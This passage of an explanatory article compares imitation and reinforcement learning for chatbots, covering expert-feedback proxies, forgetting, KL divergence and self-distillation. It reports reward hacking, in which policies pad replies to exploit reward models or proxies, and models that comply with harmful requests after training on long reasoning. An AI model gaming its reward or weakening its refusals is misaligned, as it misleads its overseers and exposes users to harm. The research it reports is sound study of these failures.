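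They also tested whether a reference prevents reward hacking, using WorldPM, a conventional reward model, instead of their own judge. When WorldPM scored replies on their own, hacking began after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was WorldPM's estimate of the chance that a reply was better than a reference, hacking began after about 4,000. In both cases the policy learned to write longer replies, which scored higher. The reference delayed hacking but did not remove WorldPM's preference for length, so longer replies could still score higher against a fixed reference.

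Using a binary win-or-loss reward also delayed hacking. With a continuous reward, padding a reply that already has a 70% chance of beating the reference can earn more reward by raising that chance to 90%. If any chance above 50% counts as a win, the padding earns nothing.

The researchers' own judge, which reasons in words before deciding, showed no such hacking under the same training settings. This was hard to predict from its accuracy, which was lower than WorldPM's. It chose the better reply in 93.3% of held-out comparisons like those in its training data, compared with 98.0% for WorldPM, and in 69.0% of less familiar ones, compared with 78.3%. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar case, in which a checklist judge did worse than specialised reward models on a standard accuracy test but trained better policies. A developer choosing a judge should therefore try each candidate in a short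 training run and have people read the results.

Judges can also be poor at recognising the tone a developer paid for. Zhang and colleagues asked three leading models whether a person or a machine had written a text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42.1% of the time, GPT-5 43.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50.7%, so none did much better than chance. Ready-made judges also tend to underrate expert human writing, so a generic reply could beat a human-written exemplar too easily. Before training, the developer can have the judge compare the exemplars with ordinary chatbot answers and check whether experts choose the same winners.

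### Stretching scarce expert feedback

An expert who wrote the exemplars could judge the model's answers directly, but reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than the expert can give. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to train with fewer expert judgments. A cheaper model, the proxy, scores most of the answers. In the basic procedure, training stops when the expert's scores start to fall. The expert then comments on fresh answers, the researchers use the comments to update the proxy, and training resumes.

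They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score when the expert judges every answer} - \text{starting score}}$$

In the experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. The savings in the table are relative to having the expert judge every answer.

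| How the proxy learns | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback in its instructions | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric in its instructions | Up to 35%, about 50 times fewer judgments | About 35%, about 30 times fewer |
| Sample judgments for each prompt | About 35%, from about 5,000 judgments | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning on written feedback, less data | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
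| Fine-tuning on written feedback, more data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubric helped considerably with stories but not with research plans, where the proxy did slightly better with its original instructions. In both cases, most of the improvement came before the first update. Ye and Benton think a proxy becomes harder to correct by changing its instructions once the policy has learned to exploit it. Most of these rubrics covered a whole task, unlike the question-specific ones in *Rubrics as Rewards*. But rubrics for individual prompts did little for stories and nothing for research plans.

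The expert's reasons were more useful than the scores. When the researchers fine-tuned a proxy on scores alone, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on the same amount of full written feedback resisted exploitation long enough for the policy to achieve the whole improvement. Training on the comments alone worked as well as using both comments and scores.

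The potential time savings are large. Based on the story experiment, full expert supervision would require roughly 150,000 judgments. At 15 minutes each, these would take one person about 19 working years, and a twentieth of them would take just under a year.

However, the study used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 in place of human experts. A group of housing advisers would disagree with each other more and write less detailed comments when tired. The study also covered only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method. The results are a good reason to ask experts to explain their judgments, but the savings with real people could be much smaller.

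## Deciding how much to do in each stage

A developer who has exemplars and a way to score answers must decide how long to imitate, when to switch to reinforcement, and whether to alternate the two or merge them. Developers usually imitate first and reinforce second, and in most of the RLSR experiments that sequence beat either stage alone. If the imitation stage is too short, the model seldom writes an answer worth rewarding, but if it is too long, the model may keep following the exemplars' patterns when a user asks for something else.

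Researchers have mostly argued about two risks. One is poor generalisation, where the model handles familiar prompts well but fails on variations of them. The other is forgetting, where training on a new task damages abilities the model already had.

### A card game and a walking route

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, who trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, as the prompt explained. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

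Every model began with some SFT. The researchers then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, in which a program checked the answers. These are the scores under the changed rules:

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, from images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation steps, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
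| Navigation steps, from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The gains from reinforcement learning are less striking than the damage from extra SFT. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed about 85% of the card games under the new rule.

Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed SFT first, because SFT stabilised the output format, and a program can reward a correct sum only if it can find the sum in the answer.

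### How much each method forgets

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured forgetting in Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and tested it on the others, along with competition maths and two safety tests. The tasks were following checkable instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU), and Countdown, an arithmetic game. For SFT, the models imitated correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points:

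| Model and new task | SFT: new task | SFT: other tasks | Reinforcement: new task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
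| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

IFEval is the closest of these tasks to ordinary chatbot use, and it is the only one on which both models learned more from SFT than from reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, lowering the SFT learning rate by a factor of ten reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data.

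It is fairer to compare models that perform equally well on the new task, because a model that has learned more may also have forgotten more. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities that SFT and reinforcement learning could each reach. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. At equal scores on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their old abilities. The gap was widest in maths, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss in other abilities.

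### The KL explanation

Both groups attribute the difference to who writes the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes them, so training can only choose among answers it was already fairly likely to give. In SFT, someone else writes them, and they may be very different from anything the model would have produced.

Shenfeld and colleagues measure the size of this change with the KL divergence, which averages the same log-ratio that the KL penalty uses:

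$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p$ is the model before training and $q$ the model after it. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed.

Suppose a model answers the tenant by suggesting a letter, suggesting an email, or inventing a deadline. The letter and the email are equally good, so a checker gives each a reward of 1 and gives the invented deadline 0. The exemplars happen to recommend an email every time.

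| Answer | Before training | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a letter | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| Suggests an email | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Invents a deadline | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Both methods remove the invented deadline, but imitation moves the model about seven times as far from its starting point because it also removes a good answer. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the policy closest to the starting model among those that are always right.

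In a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, it explained 71%. Both figures average over the old model's answers, which predicted forgetting slightly better than averaging over the new model's. Changes in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well.

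For anyone who commissions exemplars, the most useful result is that SFT forgot less than reinforcement when the researchers chose labels that required the network to change as little as possible. In the tenant's case, this would mean writing three exemplars that suggest a letter for every one that suggests an email. A model trained by SFT on a reinforced model's answers also matched reinforcement's trade-off. The loss function therefore matters less than how far the training answers are from the model's own.

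Penalising wrong answers didn't explain why GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT. On the chemistry questions, a method that rewarded the model's correct answers and ignored its mistakes caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, whereas a method that used other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much as SFT.

Chen and colleagues agree that training on the model's own answers is what protects it from forgetting, but KL divergence didn't always predict forgetting in their experiments. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also barely changed their results, except when they trained the Llama models on IFEval.

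This explanation applies only in part to open conversation, because it depends on a reward that treats all right answers alike. With such a reward, once every answer is right, changing the policy further can't raise its score. But a reward model usually scores the email slightly differently from the letter, and without a KL penalty the policy would keep shifting towards the higher-scoring one until it had moved as far as the imitator in the table. Even with a KL penalty, reinforcement in InstructGPT damaged some existing skills more than SFT had. The claim that reinforcement forgets less is well supported for checkable tasks, but it may not hold for RLHF.

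### Varying the instructions

The collapse in Chu and colleagues' experiment can be explained more simply by instructions that never varied in training than by memorised solutions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The Sokoban commands in training were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a new prompt renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the SFT models scored zero.

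The researchers then gave the models the renamed commands but graded their answers by the old ones. Qwen's score jumped to 93%. It could still solve the puzzle, but it had stopped using the instructions because they had been identical in every training example.

The remedy was to vary them. In each example, random words stood for the four directions and the prompt explained which was which. The researchers also tried adding worked reasoning to the answers. These are Qwen's results on Sokoban:

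| Training | Familiar commands | Renamed commands, average | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT with varied commands | 91% | 88% | 9% |
| SFT with worked reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% |
| SFT with both | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Brief SFT, then reinforcement | 90% | 67% | 10% |

SFT with both changes clearly beats reinforcement here, but the reinforced models may have been weak baselines. The reinforced Llama model reached only 43% even with the familiar commands. The worked reasoning also came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement on each task, so the SFT result still depended on reinforcement.

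Lin and colleagues note that they didn't test open-ended writing. Still, the fault could easily occur in a chatbot. If every exemplar comes with the instruction "answer in plain paragraphs", the model can learn to imitate the exemplars without using that line, and it may keep writing paragraphs when a customer asks for a checklist. A developer can prevent this by commissioning some answers to the same prompt under different instructions, which costs much less than adding a reinforcement stage.

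*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and proposes filtering SFT examples to narrow the generalization gap between SFT and RL in models that handle images.

### More answers per question

In most comparisons, reinforcement learning also trains on more data than SFT. With GRPO, a model may write eight answers to every question, while the SFT model is given one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference, then trained Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B on maths and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning.

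Reinforcement raised Qwen2.5's average on those other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per question did worse. SFT came close when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement had, about 39,000. It did as well as reinforcement when the researchers also added about 98,000 wrong answers to match the total number reinforcement had used, perhaps because many wrong answers contain good intermediate steps.

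The source of the answers mattered too. Answers from the reinforced version of the same model worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3 14B, and a mixture worked best. With the full-sized dataset, taking 90% of the answers from the reinforced model and 10% from Qwen3 14B produced better results than reinforcement itself. Imitation can therefore pass on the benefits of reinforcement, but someone still has to run the reinforcement first to create the model that supplies most of the answers.

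Formatting may also explain part of the gap. After SFT on Qwen3 14B's answers, Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.1% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, far worse than guessing, so the scoring program probably couldn't read many of its answers.

Hou and colleagues used a model to label the solution methods in the training answers and found 138. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on new kinds of problem. For conversation, the nearest equivalent to this variety is several good answers to one prompt that take different approaches. This is affordable with model-written answers, but it would multiply the already high cost of human-written ones.

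### Training for longer

A developer who tests too early can also misjudge SFT. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass, Qwen3 14B was better at maths but worse than before at following instructions and answering open-ended questions. After eight passes, it was better than the base model at both of these too. Its answers were longest when its scores were lowest, and became shorter as it improved.

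Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones when the number of updates was fixed. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on a hard maths competition, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. Model size also mattered. Qwen3 1.7B gained little or got worse on every test, and kept writing long answers that imitated the look of reasoning.

Ren and colleagues included one of the few measurements of open conversation in this debate, a reward model's average score for answers to AlpacaEval's prompts. These are Qwen3 14B's results after training on different solutions to the same maths problems:

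| Training answers | IFEval | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Long reasoning and a final solution | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| The same final solution alone | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 52.8% | −0.45 |

The human-written solutions were short and often skipped steps, so the last row is evidence against careless exemplars, not against human writers in general. The reward model may also simply have favored the style of the chatbot that wrote the other solutions. However, IFEval checks answers with a program, and its scores fall in the same order.

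Training on long reasoning also made the models comply with harmful requests more often, typically after justifying the response with phrases such as "for educational purposes". A rule-based check found such justifications in 67.3% of responses after training on long reasoning, 31.0% after training on the final solutions alone, and 6.3% before training. Some commissioned exemplars now include a reasoning trace, so developers who use them should test refusals at every checkpoint, even if the exemplars cover a harmless subject such as algebra.

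With equal numbers of updates on the same questions, SFT beat GRPO on all five reasoning tests, while results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of compute and GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

### What reinforcement can restore

However, longer training isn't always better. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game with the same 11-billion-parameter Llama model and with Qwen2.5 7B, testing many checkpoints instead of only the last. Llama had learned the format by checkpoint 50. Its score under the changed rule peaked at about checkpoint 140 and then declined, even though the loss and the scores under the familiar rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the score lost late in SFT, but rarely beat the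 earlier peak.

They found a similar pattern after training Qwen2.5 7B on a broader set of maths problems:

| Test | Best early SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average | 59.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Six other tests, average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |

Although the average recovered, instruction following hardly did, which is a problem for chatbots. With Qwen2.5 3B, the average recovered less. It peaked early at 46.4, fell to 42.0, and then rose to 43.6.

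The comparison slightly overstates SFT's performance, because the researchers chose its best checkpoint using the same tests they reported. The highest of many scores is partly due to luck. A developer needs one set of tests for choosing the checkpoint and another for judging it.

Reinforcement worked only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model got roughly 40% to 80% of the familiar problems right. This is because the model learns from differences between answers to the same prompt during reinforcement. If it is right 40% of the time on every prompt, 98% of groups of eight answers will contain both right and wrong ones. That share falls to 83% if the model is right 80% of the time, and to 34% if it is right 95% of the time.

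This range begins well after the early peak, so the best checkpoint to release without reinforcement learning may be a poor one to start reinforcement learning from. The developer has to know which use the checkpoint is for. The exact range comes from one card game, so it can't be a rule for conversation, but the principle should apply wherever the reward compares a model's own answers.

Jin and colleagues saw an early peak and then a decline, while Ren and colleagues saw an early dip and then a recovery. Their models, data and number of passes all differed. Neither group can predict which pattern a new project will follow, so a fixed number of passes is a poor way to decide when to stop.

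### When learning style damages content

*LIMA* proposed that imitation mostly teaches style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether learning a style could by itself make a model forget what is true. It used a simple mathematical model, not a language model. The model takes a list of numbers that represents a prompt and picks one of several tokens. Half of the tokens mean one answer and half mean the other, so tokens in the same half are synonyms, like "4" and "four".

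A token's score is the sum of a part for meaning, shared by every token with that meaning, and a part for style. The highest-scoring token wins. Suppose the question is whether the landlord may keep the whole deposit, and the right answer is no:

| Token | Meaning | Style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| "Yes" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The model has the meaning right but answers "Yes" because a strong preference for that word, learned from an earlier teacher, outweighs the correct answer's small lead. This can happen even if every demonstration that taught the preference was correct.

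Liang and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions. The model starts with a perfect score on one task and no preference among styles. The next task has a different mix of prompts, and its teacher prefers particular wordings more strongly for one answer than for the other. SFT then causes errors on both tasks, while reinforcement, which rewards any correct wording, causes none. In simulations with eight consecutive tasks, SFT forgot more than reinforcement at every learning rate. The part of this gap due to style disappeared when the teachers had no preferred wording. In theory, it also disappears if SFT continues for long enough, so stopping early can again look worse than stopping late.

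In the model studied, SFT and reinforcement change the meaning part in the same direction, and SFT changes it more, which contradicts the idea that imitation teaches only style. For a given prompt, reinforcement's step equals SFT's step multiplied by the probability the model already gives to the correct answer. If that probability is 5%, SFT moves the meaning 20 times as far. This is an argument for imitating first, when the model is seldom right, and reinforcing later. The researchers built a stylistic preference into the teacher, so SFT was bound to learn it. Their finding is that this preference can reduce accuracy.

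It is unknown whether the same interference occurs in a chatbot with billions of parameters. It would be worth checking a model's factual answers after any training meant to change only its tone.

### Keeping the exemplars but training on the model's own answers

If exemplars cause trouble because they differ from the model's own answers, a developer can try to reduce that difference. The simplest way is to alternate between generating answers and training on them. In a method that Chen and colleagues call Iterative-SFT, the model writes new answers at the start of each pass, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model imitates those. On IFEval and MMLU, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters learned at least about as much as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. Generating the answers only once, before training began, didn't prevent forgetting as well.

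For advice to tenants, housing advisers would have to take the program's place. They could choose the best of several model replies and correct only its errors, which would keep most of the wording close to what the model would have written. None of these studies tested light editing, but the KL explanation suggests training on lightly edited replies should cause less forgetting than training on answers written from scratch. Light editing would also lose some of the benefit of hiring a good writer.

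Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use exemplars without asking the model to copy them. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), puts the same model in two roles. The student sees only the prompt. The teacher also sees the exemplar, along with an instruction to answer in its own words. The student writes a reply, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. In its basic form, the method minimises

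$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

where $c$ is the exemplar. This is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each token earns

$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student begins its reply to the tenant with "By law your landlord has" and gives "14" a probability of 0.3 as the next token. The teacher was given an exemplar with no deadline in it and gives "14" a probability of only 0.03, so the reward for that token is $\log(0.03/0.3) \approx -2.3$. The student gives "a" a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, perhaps to begin "a deadline that depends on where you live", so the reward for that token is $\log(0.4/0.1) \approx 1.4$.

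Like the expert in DAgger, the teacher responds to situations created by the learner's own actions. It also receives the exemplar for the prompt, whereas the reward in Self-Rewarding PPO reflects only general patterns across the exemplars.

The method depends on the model understanding an example it is shown. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on requests that require choosing the right software tool. The model chose correctly 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with a demonstration. The perfect score isn't surprising, since the demonstration contained the right choice, but the researchers also read 50 explanations from the teacher (the model with the demonstration) and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

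In tests on chemistry, medical questions, tool use and news events, models trained with SDFT learned the new material better than models trained with SFT and forgot less. A model trained with SDFT on three of these skills in a row kept the earlier ones, while the SFT model lost each skill as it started on the next. The loss worked best with KL measured in the opposite direction, and the teacher's parameters were a moving average of the student's.

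*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes methods that are closely related to SDFT but give the teacher different information, such as the answer to a maths problem or the error message from a failed attempt.

Self-distillation suits a developer who wants to add a skill or policy to a working chatbot. A base model is less likely to follow the instructions given to the teacher, so it would still need some SFT. Because the teacher answers in its own words, it may also lose the exemplars' voice. To check for this before training, the developer can ask the exemplar writers to read a hundred of the teacher's replies. If the voice is missing there, the student won't learn it. Exemplars containing facts the model hasn't learned are also still a problem, because the teacher can copy a detail such as "21 days" from the exemplar, while the student has to guess it.

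### Choosing the division

The developer of an open-ended chatbot can decide how much to do in each stage by testing each saved checkpoint with eight replies to each of a few hundred ordinary prompts, with prompts that change the instructions, and with questions the model could answer before training. Imitation training has probably gone far enough when format errors have levelled off and most prompts produce a mixture of good and bad replies. The suggestions below are judgments based largely on maths and games, so the developer should run a short trial before ordering a large number of exemplars.

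| Situation | Suggested division | Warning sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model continues the user's text instead of answering | Imitate a small, varied set of exemplars before any reinforcement | Almost no replies are usable | Make more passes, then add exemplars for the prompts that still fail |
| Tone and layout are right, but the quality of advice varies | Stop imitating and reinforce from comparisons or rubrics | The reward rises but people's blind ratings don't | Stop the run and correct the reward |
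| The exemplars are excellent, but no judge can score answers reliably | Rely mainly on imitation, with several good answers to important prompts | The model ignores a request for a different format | Commission answers to the same prompts under different instructions |
| A working chatbot needs a new skill or policy | Try self-distillation, or imitation of its own corrected answers | Scores on older abilities fall | Lower the learning rate or return to an earlier checkpoint |
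| Long imitation has already damaged other abilities | Go back to the best early checkpoint, or reinforce if it no longer exists | Instruction following stays low after reinforcement | Repeat SFT with more varied instructions |
| The exemplars include long reasoning | Train a large model for several passes, and give a small one shorter answers | Answers stay long without improving, or refusals weaken | Remove the reasoning from some exemplars and add examples of refusals |
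| Experts often prefer the model's answers to the exemplars | Keep imitation short and pay the experts to judge | More imitation lowers blind ratings | Commission exemplars only where the model still loses |
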